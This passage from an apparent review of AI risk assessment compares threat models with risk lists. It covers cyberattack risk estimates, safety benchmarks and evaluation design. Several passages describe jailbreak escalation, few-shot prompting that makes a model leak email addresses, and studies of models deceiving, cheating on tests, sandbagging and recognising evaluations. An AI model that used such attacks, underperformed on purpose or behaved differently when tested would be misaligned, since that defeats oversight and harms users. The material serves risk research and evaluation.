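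Next they break each scenario into the four factors, and the probability of success into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But experts who estimate many narrow steps may have different attacks in mind, and the product of their answers may not describe any attack that could happen. An expert asked only whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on experience of how often they do, by any route. The team therefore stops dividing a step once an expert can estimate it.

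In the third step, the team estimates a baseline, the risk without AI, from historical rates, case studies and incident reports. An expert reviews each baseline. To test this safeguard, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. More teams should copy this test, although one reviewer catching three errors is little evidence that reviewers would catch smaller ones. The step works differently for loss of control, because nobody can lose control of AI in a world without it.

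The team then picks indicators, measurable results that stand in for how useful an AI system would be to an attacker. Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding flaws in software. They rejected most of the other benchmarks for using multiple-choice questions or having another AI system mark the answers.

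The fifth step connects the indicators to the factors, and it depends almost entirely on judgement. An expert takes a benchmark task, supposes that it is the hardest one an AI model can solve, and estimates how likely an attacker with full access to the model is to succeed at a given step of the attack. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them alone. For a single scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert must give 50 such estimates.

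SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to do this, and nine agreed. They covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The other eight scenarios rely on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model that played five security experts with different backgrounds.

Finally, a computer combines the estimates by simulation. In each of many rounds, it picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round avoids mixing one person's pessimistic estimates with another's optimistic ones. The result is a spread of estimates for the average annual loss, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that the expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". The spread shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

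### More risk in seven scenarios, less in two

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues estimated a higher risk with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Their estimates were much higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. Existing AI raised the estimated risk most for amateur phishing. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across the scenarios.

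Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and their own results show why. In two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when the attackers used the AI of 2025. Part of the explanation could be real, since the simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones in the baseline, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, the method calculates the mean from the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

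$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline estimate for a ransom has a minimum of $1 million, a most likely value of $2 million, and a maximum of $21 million, which gives a mean of $5 million. A simulated expert who thinks AI will help the attackers raises the most likely value to $2.5 million, but gives a range of only $2 million to $3 million. The mean falls to $2.5 million, so the calculated risk halves even though the expert believes the risk has gone up.

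The team could compare human and simulated experts on the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so in some cases the humans expected a total increase in risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the humans are right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably much too low. But some of the humans' answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

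Another weakness of the phishing result is that phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither benchmark tests. The simulated experts had to infer how convincing a model's emails would be from its success at hacking puzzles. They may well have been right, because language models are good at writing emails, but then the estimate comes from general knowledge and the benchmark adds very little.

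### A catalogue of steps

For the steps within each attack, SaferAI used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real attacks. Its top level has 14 "tactics", each an attacker's aim, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it or stealing data. Each tactic has techniques listed below it, which are specific ways of achieving that aim.

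Much of the blackout chain is easy to translate into ATT&CK's terms. The group gains "initial access" when the employee falls for a phishing message in step 3. Moving from the office network to the control systems is "lateral movement", and disrupting the supply is "impact". But ATT&CK covers only what attackers do, so an analyst who relied on it alone would leave out the AI company's release of the model in step 1 and the people who are hurt in step 6.

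Murray and colleagues had to make further decisions to turn the catalogue into a threat model, because attackers skip tactics, repeat them and change their order. For each scenario, they decided which tactics the attack needed and left out any whose failure would not stop it. They also decided how the techniques within a tactic combine. Sometimes an attacker needs all of them, and sometimes one is enough. Sometimes an attacker can try only one, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim.

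ATT&CK is a long list, but its entries are steps in an attack instead of risks, which makes it useful for building threat models. Two teams that describe an attack with the same 14 tactics can see where their accounts differ, and one team can reuse another's estimate for a single tactic. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control. In those areas each team has to invent its own steps, just as people who write risk lists invent their own categories.

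### Why threat models need lists and can multiply like them

Every method described so far depends on lists. Wisakanto's method requires a taxonomy of system aspects, Chin chose six risks because people commonly discuss them, and SaferAI combined lists of attackers, targets and methods. An omission from any of these lists carries over into the threat models. For example, a scale of attackers that runs from hobbyists to states leaves out new kinds, such as an AI agent acting on its own, so no combination of the listed items will include them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours scenarios that have been common in the past, but think this may be acceptable for forecasts covering the next 12 months.

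In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) argues that sound quantitative risk assessment for AI is "impossible" without a comprehensive taxonomy. Huwyler proposes one with nine domains and 53 "sub-threats", and links each domain to types of business loss such as legal penalties and damage to reputation. All 133 AI incidents that Huwyler examined fitted into the taxonomy, with 61% in the misuse domain and 27% in the unreliable outputs domain. The paper explains how a company could turn the categories into estimates of financial loss but doesn't work through an example.

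SaferAI's cyber study is a counterexample to the strong version of Huwyler's claim. It produced estimates for nine scenarios without a comprehensive taxonomy of AI threats, using lists that other people had written for other purposes. A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Without some taxonomy, an analyst can model a scenario but cannot tell how much of the total risk it represents.

Threat models can also multiply faster than entries on a list. SaferAI's 560 combinations come from five levels of attacker, 16 sectors and seven methods of attack. An eighth method would add one entry to a list but 80 possible scenarios. The effort of modelling each scenario is the main limit on their number.

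The 22 experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely welcomed the prospect of many models. One reason is that different decisions require different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs to know whether the risk is above a threshold, while a company choosing between safeguards needs to know accurately how each would interrupt the chain. Another reason is that agreement between models with different assumptions is reassuring, and disagreement helps identify which assumption matters. Two models might give very different expected losses but rank two safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to decide between them.

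Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, which combines several models and gives more weight to those that have predicted well. The comparison only partly holds, because models of catastrophic AI risk have no record of predictions to weigh. Ten models built on the same expert's guesses would also agree with one another, just as lists copied from one another do. Still, two threat models of the same attack can contradict each other at a particular step, which two entries on a list almost never do. Whether these contradictions lead to agreement depends on teams modelling the same attacks in comparable ways.

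### Steps that succeed or fail together

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating all the connections between parameters is a lot of work, because $n$ parameters form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45.

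Ignoring the connections can change the answer a great deal. In the example of the attack that costs $40 million a year, suppose nobody knows whether a new AI model is good at hacking. If it is, the three steps succeed with probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.35. If it isn't, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the two cases are equally likely, the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, as before. But an attempt succeeds 19.6% of the time in the first case and 0.1% in the second, for an average of 9.85%. The expected loss is therefore $98.5 million a year, about two and a half times as much, although the average probability for each step is the same.

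A Bayesian network deals with this by making the shared cause explicit. It is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain fact and each arrow points from one fact to another that depends on it. Here one box would be "the AI model is good at hacking", with an arrow to each of the three steps. If the first step succeeds, the probability that the model is good at hacking rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of the second step rises from 0.4 to 0.58. After two successes, the third step has a probability of 0.34. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps again gives 9.85%.

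SaferAI uses a fairly simple network. Murray and colleagues ask experts to judge each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and they tie the steps to the same benchmark scores, which captures part of the dependence between steps. They leave out the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, which probably makes the estimates too low, because easier attacks should attract more people.

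If an AI model deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, the indicators will also be too low in every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this probability would outweigh any other parameter if they included it in the network.

Another group led by Jackson proposed in 2026 to use Bayesian networks for setting risk thresholds. The network represents the conditions that together determine whether a cyber threat has become intolerable, including the strength of the defences, rather than following one attack step by step. If the probability that the threat is intolerable crossed an agreed line, it would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment. Such a threshold accounts for changes outside the AI model, so the risk could cross the line because defenders had fallen behind, even if the model's test scores hadn't changed.

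Such a network is difficult to use because it needs so much information. A yes-or-no box with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and a box with ten requires 1,024. Jackson and colleagues also point out that a standard network can't contain loops. It can show that better defences reduce attacks, but it can't also show that fewer attacks lead companies to spend less on defence.

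### Little data and few chances to be proved wrong

The workshop found faults in every source of data. Benchmarks are better at showing whether an AI model has an ability than how often criminals would use it. Incident reports have gaps and biases, and they seldom record what AI contributed. Experts who understand both AI and, say, biological weapons are rare, and they too need data to base their judgements on. The baseline is also getting harder to measure, because as criminals come to use AI routinely, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare against.

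The experts did not agree on how to structure a model either. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks rest on different assumptions about how harm unfolds, and none is generally accepted for AI. Adding detail does not always improve a model, because each added step needs an estimate, and a large model full of guesses can look more accurate than a small one. Most models also leave out the defender's reactions, but in a real attack, which can last for weeks, both sides keep changing their tactics. Modellers can represent this only by adding more parameters that nobody knows how to estimate.

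Scenarios that nobody models are a separate problem. A Bayesian network would normally include a "leak" term for them, which is the probability that the harm happens by some route not in the diagram. This is a version of Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that it matters. Workshop participants concluded that many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the total risk, and they produce even that only if the estimates for the modelled scenarios are not too high. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

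Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for bias or for diffuse risks that build up over time, such as labour market disruption. It doesn't fit gradual disempowerment or most of the polycrisis account, because these involve no distinct attempts to count and no moment when an attempt succeeds.

Validation may be the hardest problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that validating a model of catastrophes requires comparing it with catastrophes, which the model is meant to prevent. Even a model of ordinary crime can take years to validate. In the invented example, suppose that 95% of successful attacks cost $2 million and 5% cost $162 million, so that the average is still $10 million. About four years in five would pass without a large attack, and the total loss in each of those years would be about $8 million. Someone who checked the $40 million estimate against three years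 of data would more likely than not see no large attack and conclude that the estimate was five times too high.

Parts of a threat model are easier to check than the whole. An uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI, can test the estimate for a single step. Modellers can also vary each input to see which ones change the result, and record their assumptions so they know what to revise when one turns out to be false.

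Murray and colleagues have made at least one prediction that could fail. One of their models implies that once AI can solve every BountyBench task, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt the victim's data. Companies that track cybercrime should be able to detect an increase of that size. The evidence would be messy, because criminals' habits are changing at the same time as AI. But if AI reached that level and the number of attacks stayed flat, the team would have to revise the model.

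### What AI companies publish

Companies' public safety frameworks contain little evidence that they use threat models to decide what is safe to release. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 frameworks and scored risk modelling separately. Meta scored highest on it with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The others scored between 4% and 29%.

Meta links each outcome it wants to prevent to a threat scenario and the AI abilities that scenario would require. One outcome is a break-in at a well-defended company in which AI would carry out the whole operation, from entering the network to stealing the company's most valuable secrets. xAI describes five steps by which someone could develop a biological or chemical weapon with AI. The graders considered this the only published risk model in any of the frameworks.

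None of the 12 companies published a probability or severity score for a risk model. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, but doesn't rate particular pathways. NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but the formula doesn't appear to be connected to any scenario. The companies also scored 10% or less on updating their risk models with the results of red-teaming, in which experts try to make an AI model behave dangerously. A scenario that a company wrote before testing could therefore stay the same whatever the tests found.

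These marks should be read with some caution. The graders worked at SaferAI, which promotes quantitative risk modelling, and they took their criteria from a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write. They read only the companies' frameworks, so a company with detailed threat models in its internal files would get no credit for them. Companies can have good reasons to keep such files private, because a precise account of how to attack a power grid is also useful to attackers. Some workshop participants suggested publishing the structure of a model and sharing the sensitive details only with trusted bodies. The marks may also be out of date, since Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026, after the grading period ended.

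A company can publish a pathway without doing much to block it. Scores for risk treatment, which covers security, safeguards and monitoring, ranged from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic across the 12 companies.

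## Which form gives better evaluations

AI companies publish few threat models but many test results. Most public safety tests start from a list. Someone names a risk, writes prompts that invite a model to contribute to it, and counts how often the model complies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the makers of 170 (81%) had fixed both the risk and the prompts in advance. A much smaller group of tests starts from the steps of an attack and measures how far a model gets.

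### From 24 documents to 5,694 prompts

The AIR 2024 taxonomy is a list of risks that was turned into a test. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compiled it by going line by line through eight government documents from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies, extracting every risk and merging those that differed only in wording. This left 314 risk types, grouped into 45 broader categories, then 16, then four. A single clause could add an entry. Accounting, for example, became its own risk type because Google's policy for its Gemma models mentions unlicensed accounting, which no other company's policy did.

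The list was meant to cover risks that companies legally prohibit, so it records what users may not do. It leaves out the safety frameworks that companies use to decide whether to release a model, even though those frameworks are where companies come closest to describing how a catastrophe would happen.

*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the list into a test. Language models drafted prompts for each risk type and people edited them, sometimes restating a request in an unusual dialect or attributing it to an authority. The test has 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk type. GPT-4o, which had helped draft the prompts, also scored the replies, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an evasive answer and 0 for help. The main measure is the refusal rate, the share of replies that score 1.

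Across the 22 models tested, average refusal rates ranged from 15% to 89%, though these scores are now out of date. After OpenAI removed military uses from its list of prohibited uses, its newer models refused fewer than 10% of the military prompts. The benchmark correctly detected the policy change, but it could not show whether military use of those models had become more dangerous.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

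If a model refuses 95% of hateful requests and 85% of sexual ones, the number of bad answers still depends on how many people ask. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple correction:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They took refusal rates for an old model, Claude 3 Haiku, from AIR-Bench and prevalence from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Per million queries, the formula gives:

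| Category | Refusal rate | Such queries | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The last two results differ from those Yu and colleagues report (about 11,500 and 1,200), which don't follow from their formula. The corrected figures support their point just as well. The model refused sexual requests slightly more often than violent ones, but it would let through about six times as many sexual requests.

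The correction assumes that the model treats ordinary users' questions like the benchmark's prompts, which is doubtful. It also counts replies without measuring how much harm each could do. One useful answer about a pathogen could do more damage than 9,000 erotic stories, but weighting by frequency alone would put the pathogen at the bottom of the table, so an estimate of harm needs to include severity as well. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines.

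Yu and colleagues show how much has to be added to a score before it becomes an estimate of loss. In an existing benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to 0.6% of attempts to make it infringe copyright. They assume that 1% of queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of infringements lead to a legal claim, that a medium-sized platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that a claim costs $31,591:

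$$0.006 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 \times 3{,}600{,}000 \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$13{,}600 \text{ a year}$$

They round this to $10,000 because the inputs are rough. Only the first of the five factors comes from the benchmark. The other four describe users, courts and the size of the platform, and all five together form a small threat model. With a hundred times the traffic, the expected loss would be a hundred times larger, but the benchmark score would be the same.

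Yu and colleagues illustrate the same point with newer models in their own trial benchmark, which covers American teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT, so Yu and colleagues put the potential burden from OpenAI's model at about 14 times that of Anthropic's. This is an estimate of exposure, based partly on assumed usage, and they don't present it as a count of people harmed. A parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate of inadequate replies, while a public health official needs the estimated burden.

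### Twelve hazards and a grade

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit association that develops AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) has a much shorter list than AIR 2024, with 12 hazards that include violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, privacy and hate. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each hazard. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as pretending to be a safety researcher. A panel of language models checks whether each reply breaks the rules for any hazard.

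A system's score is the percentage of its replies that break the rules. "Excellent" requires a score of 0.1% or less. The lower grades depend on how the score compares with a reference score, which MLCommons takes from the better-performing small open models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times the reference. If a chatbot breaks the rules in 1.2% of replies and the reference is 1%, it gets a "Good". If the open models improve until the reference is 0.5%, the same chatbot drops to "Fair" without having changed. These relative grades help a buyer see whether a product has fallen behind, but they can't serve as a fixed limit on danger.

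The overall grade also weighs every hazard equally. With 12,000 prompts, a system can give 12 bad replies and still be "Excellent", whether those replies are all libels or all instructions for a weapon. The separate grade for each hazard would show the difference, but hacking falls under "nonviolent crimes" along with theft, fraud and drug offences, so a reader can't get a result for cyberattacks alone.

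AILuminate and AIR-Bench would sometimes score the same reply in opposite ways. AILuminate's rules allow a chatbot to give medical advice if it adds a disclaimer, and its graders ignore whether the advice is correct. Under AIR-Bench's general rule, a reply that helps with a risky request scores zero even with a disclaimer. Each benchmark measures compliance with its own rules, and a patient who follows bad advice is in the same position whichever rules are applied.

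Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish hazard, harm and risk, and say they did not develop their taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. They also warn that an expert attacker who adapted to a particular model would get far more bad replies than the test does. In a side study for the project, the company PRISM Eval started with prompts that worked 8% of the time and raised this to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automated improvement. A score from fixed prompts can therefore understate by a factor of ten how often a determined user would succeed, and determined users matter most for weapons.

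### One entry, three mechanisms

A test can start from a list and still take account of mechanisms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, the auditors who reserve most of their grading rules for their own use, published one worked example in full. The entry is the leakage of personal data, and before testing anything they name three ways it can happen:

- Disclosure: someone enters personal data into a conversation, and the model later reveals it to another party.
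- Memorisation: the model repeats personal data from its training text.
- Cross-customer contamination: data from one client of a shared system turns up in another client's results.

The disclosure example uses published results from an earlier benchmark on GPT-4-0314, a very old model that serves only to show the method. The test puts email addresses in the model's context and then prompts the model to reveal them. The model revealed none when given a plain request, but it revealed them 51% of the time after one example of a model giving away such data and 84% of the time after three examples.

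Galdon Clavell and colleagues base the grade on the worst result, which earns an E, the lowest grade. The average of the three results is 45%, which would hide the most useful finding, that the model's refusals hold against an attacker who makes little effort but fail under slight pressure. A deployer can act on that finding, for example by filtering planted examples out of users' messages.

Naming the mechanisms also changes the scoring. Memorisation reaches the top severity level at a rate of 30%, but disclosure reaches it only at 60%, because a person who typed in an address knows that the system has it. A rate of 51% would be level 5 for memorisation and level 4 for disclosure. These thresholds are a first attempt based on the auditors' judgement. "Severity" is a slightly misleading name, since the levels mostly track how often the model fails, not what happens to the person whose data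 leaks.

Nobody has yet written a test for cross-customer contamination, and the scheme shows this as an empty slot under the entry. A reader looking at a privacy score in AIR-Bench or AILuminate couldn't tell that it left out one of the three routes.

The chain is still incomplete, because the 84% applies only once an attacker has access to a conversation that contains someone else's data and can plant examples in it. An estimate of harm would have to multiply the 84% by how often that happens, which depends on how a company has built its product.

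In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) at Amazon took a similar approach to deception and related behaviour. They began with a list of seven risks, such as cheating on safety tests and sabotaging research. They paired each risk with types of situation likely to bring it out, and for each pairing wrote down why the situation should prompt the behaviour and what would count as a sign of it. Games with hidden information, for example, give a model a reason to bluff. They generated more than 1,000 scenarios from 25 pairings and tested 11 models on them. The rate of risky behaviour ranged from 14% to 73%.

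Newer generations of models did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues suggest that they may have become better at recognising a test. A low rate could then mean either that a model is honest or that it recognised the test. The pairings describe how to make a behaviour appear, which is an advance on asking a model whether it would lie, but not how a lie in one of these scenarios would lead to harm outside it.

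### Tests aimed at the costly stages

Google DeepMind's work on cyberattacks reverses the order by starting with the attack and ending with the test. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that the main danger is that AI lets attackers carry out resource-intensive parts of an attack with few resources. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and detailed histories of real break-ins, to choose seven typical attacks, including phishing, malware and the use of unreported software flaws. They favoured attacks that are common, damaging and likely to become easier with AI.

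They divided each attack into seven stages, from studying the target to carrying out the final aim, and used the histories and a survey of experts to find the stages that require the most resources from attackers. They chose the tests only after finding these stages, and used 50 private hacking puzzles that exercise the skills those stages require.

An example with invented numbers shows the reason for this order. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of skilled work, including 60 days to find a flaw and four to write messages. An AI model that halves the writing time saves the attackers two days, while one that halves the search time saves them 30. An evaluation based on a list of cyber skills would score the two models equally, because each improves one skill.

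Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of the 50 puzzles, a result that later models have long surpassed. The model succeeded in 40% of attempts at avoiding detection and 6% of attempts at exploiting flaws. Yet most existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and staying inside a network. Part of the difference in success rates may come from the puzzles, since those on exploitation required long sequences of exact commands. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues could conclude that defenders should look hard at how well they detect an intruder who is already inside.

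The study proposes to score models by how much they reduce an attacker's costs, but it measures success rates on puzzles, and estimating costs from those rates requires judgement. Its evidence about attackers includes records of known state-backed groups using Google's own Gemini, so it likely underrepresents attackers whom Google did not spot or who used other companies' models.

Separate puzzles also don't show whether a model can combine the stages of an attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that this much newer model solved 20 of 22 self-contained tasks at least once. Its average success rate was 59% in another suite, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole attack and recover from its mistakes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because solving a task at least once is an easier standard than an average success rate. But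 a reader who saw only the task results would expect the model to do better in the longer scenarios than it did.

### A whole network at once

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tests the stages together by letting a model attack a simulated company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

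The AI Security Institute then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did.

When a model runs the whole attack, the result reflects how the steps depend on one another, which is hard to estimate on paper. If the designers don't plant a route, the model can also find one they never thought of. Yu and colleagues found only two benchmarks in 210 that could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. An attack test with no planted route can do so too, but only inside one network.

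The result has clear limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation had no security team watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had switched off its safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would do the same about 5% of the time, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

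In the blackout chain, the test is relevant to the middle stage, when the attackers move from a first foothold to the systems they want. It can show that defenders should no longer count on this stage being slow or difficult, but not whether a criminal group would choose a blackout over a ransom, or whether the operators would contain the damage in time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew roughly this conclusion when it told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

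The safeguards need a test of their own, and here a refusal rate becomes useful again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on the attack. If an attacker needs only one answer and can make 20 independent attempts, the chance of getting it is

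$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 83\%$$

If the attacker needs ten answers in a row and a single refusal ends the attempt, the chance of success is $0.085^{10}$, or about 1 in 50 billion. Real attacks fall somewhere between these extremes. OpenAI also applies stricter limits and closer monitoring to accounts it considers risky. A safeguard with the same refusal rate can be nearly useless or nearly perfect, and evaluators can't tell which without a description of the attack.

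### The same risk under four tests

For cyberattacks, the tests compare as follows:

| Test | What a score means | What it misses | Decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | How often a model refuses prohibited requests | How many people ask, and what they could do with the answer | Retrain the model or revise the policy |
| AILuminate | How a chatbot compares with good open models | Expert attackers; cybercrime as a separate result | Choose between products |
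| DeepMind's stages | Which costly skills a model has | Whether the model can combine them | Strengthen defences at a particular stage |
| UK network test | Whether a model can complete an intrusion alone | Motives, live defenders, safeguards | Restrict access and prepare defenders |

AIR-Bench and AILuminate measure whether a model agrees to help, and the other two measure whether it is able to. A model that refuses everything is as harmless today as one that lacks the ability to help, but it becomes dangerous as soon as someone removes its safeguards. A list can also include abilities, and a threat model also needs an estimate of whether the model will comply when the attacker asks for help, so the difference isn't inherent to either form. But people who start from a list of prohibited uses tend to write prompts and count refusals, because a prohibition is easy to turn into a request that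 a model should refuse.

### Empty squares on the map

A list makes it easier to find gaps in existing tests. Zeng and colleagues compared the 45 middle-level categories of AIR 2024 with three leading benchmarks. HarmBench, which concentrates on catastrophic risks, covered 12 of them. HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older benchmarks, covered 32. For 21 of the 45 categories, at most one of the three benchmarks had a test.

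All three omitted several categories, including discrimination, non-consensual nudity, discouraging people from voting, and automated decisions such as loan approvals. European, American and Chinese rules all mention automated decisions. SALAD-Bench combines benchmarks written by several teams, but it still lacked these categories.

The exercise is biased because Zeng and colleagues built their own benchmark from the same list, so it covers all 45 categories, much as La Malfa and colleagues' taxonomy of workplace risks had no gaps by its own standards. A coverage figure also gives every missing category equal weight, so "disrupting social order" counts for as much as non-consensual nudity. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* itself warns that wider coverage is not always good, since some of the risks that Chinese regulators make companies list, such as "undermining national unity",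 amount to censorship.

A filled square can mislead too. A benchmark with a few puzzles about software flaws would count as covering cyberattacks, which would hide the neglect of reconnaissance and evasion that Rodriguez and colleagues found. They noticed those gaps because they worked from the stages of an attack. A list shows which subjects nobody tests, while a threat model shows which steps within a subject are untested.

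The format of the tests leaves gaps that neither kind of map would show. Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks, or 68%, use a single prompt and reply. These can't detect a danger that builds up over a long conversation or while an agent works unattended for hours. Only 72 benchmarks describe their own blind spots, though the rest could easily do so. The counts are approximate because the benchmarks were sorted by hand.

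### Which gaps matter

Testers can use a threat model to rank the gaps it exposes by how much each one affects the final estimate. Murray and colleagues give this as one of its main uses. In the blackout chain, five steps with a probability of one half each gave a total of about 3%. If the testers are fairly sure about the step in which an employee falls for a message, and put it between 0.45 and 0.55, the total lies between 2.8% and 3.4%, so a better test of phishing would change little. If they have almost no idea whether the attackers can reach the control systems, and put that step anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the total lies between 0.6% and 5.6%. A test of that step could change somebody's decision, so it should come first.

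Nobody can do this for everything on a list. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current modelling methods can't handle as many variables and interactions as the MIT repository's range of risks would require. Testers therefore have to choose which chains to write, and they tend to choose familiar ones. A team that started with weapons and cyberattacks could keep improving its tests for years without ever considering a bank that lets a chatbot decide on loans.

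The loan example shows what each form contributes. Zeng and colleagues found the gap by comparing lists and wrote prompts to fill it. One prompt describes an invented customer who wants to borrow $50,000 and asks the model for a decision. Most models gave a decision without warning against using it in real life, and scored badly.

But a short threat model of the same risk suggests that refusal is the wrong thing to measure. In it, a bank connects a model to its application system, the model rates some group of applicants unfairly, no employee checks the decisions, and people who could have repaid a loan don't get one. Evaluators can test the second step by changing one detail of an application, such as the applicant's name or dialect, and seeing whether the decision changes. They can test the third by giving bank staff some faulty decisions and counting how many they catch. A model that refused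 every such prompt would pass AIR-Bench but be useless to the bank, which would buy a different one. Zeng and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that their benchmark treats the model as the whole system, although a real system may include human checks.

The threat model is therefore the better guide for designing an individual evaluation, because it identifies what to measure and what a result would change. A list is better for auditing a whole programme of tests. Evaluators can start with a broad list, write a rough chain of half a dozen steps for each untested subject that could do serious harm, and then build expensive tests only for the steps that are both uncertain and decisive. Writing a rough chain takes an afternoon, while building a simulated network takes a team of specialists much longer.

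This works best where people know the steps, as they do in cybersecurity. For loss of control, a tester may have little more than a list of worrying behaviours and guesses about when they would appear. Kumarage and colleagues' pairings of risks and situations are a reasonable start, as long as nobody takes a low rate of deception to mean a low probability of catastrophe.

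## Which form better guides money and effort

Anyone with a budget for reducing AI risk needs to know how much harm the next dollar would prevent. People working from a risk list usually score each entry for likelihood and severity, then pay for measures against the highest-scoring entries until the money runs out. A threat model lets them ask instead which step a measure would interrupt and how much that would lower the expected loss.

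*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) includes ranking risk-reduction efforts among the purposes of risk management. This differs from ranking risks, because a very large risk that nobody knows how to reduce belongs at the top of a list of risks, while efforts to reduce it belong near the bottom of a list of efforts.

### Ratings on a grid

The commonest tool for scoring is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Each cell carries a priority, often shown as a colour. Organisations use such grids for terrorism, road building, climate change and much else. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found four faults:

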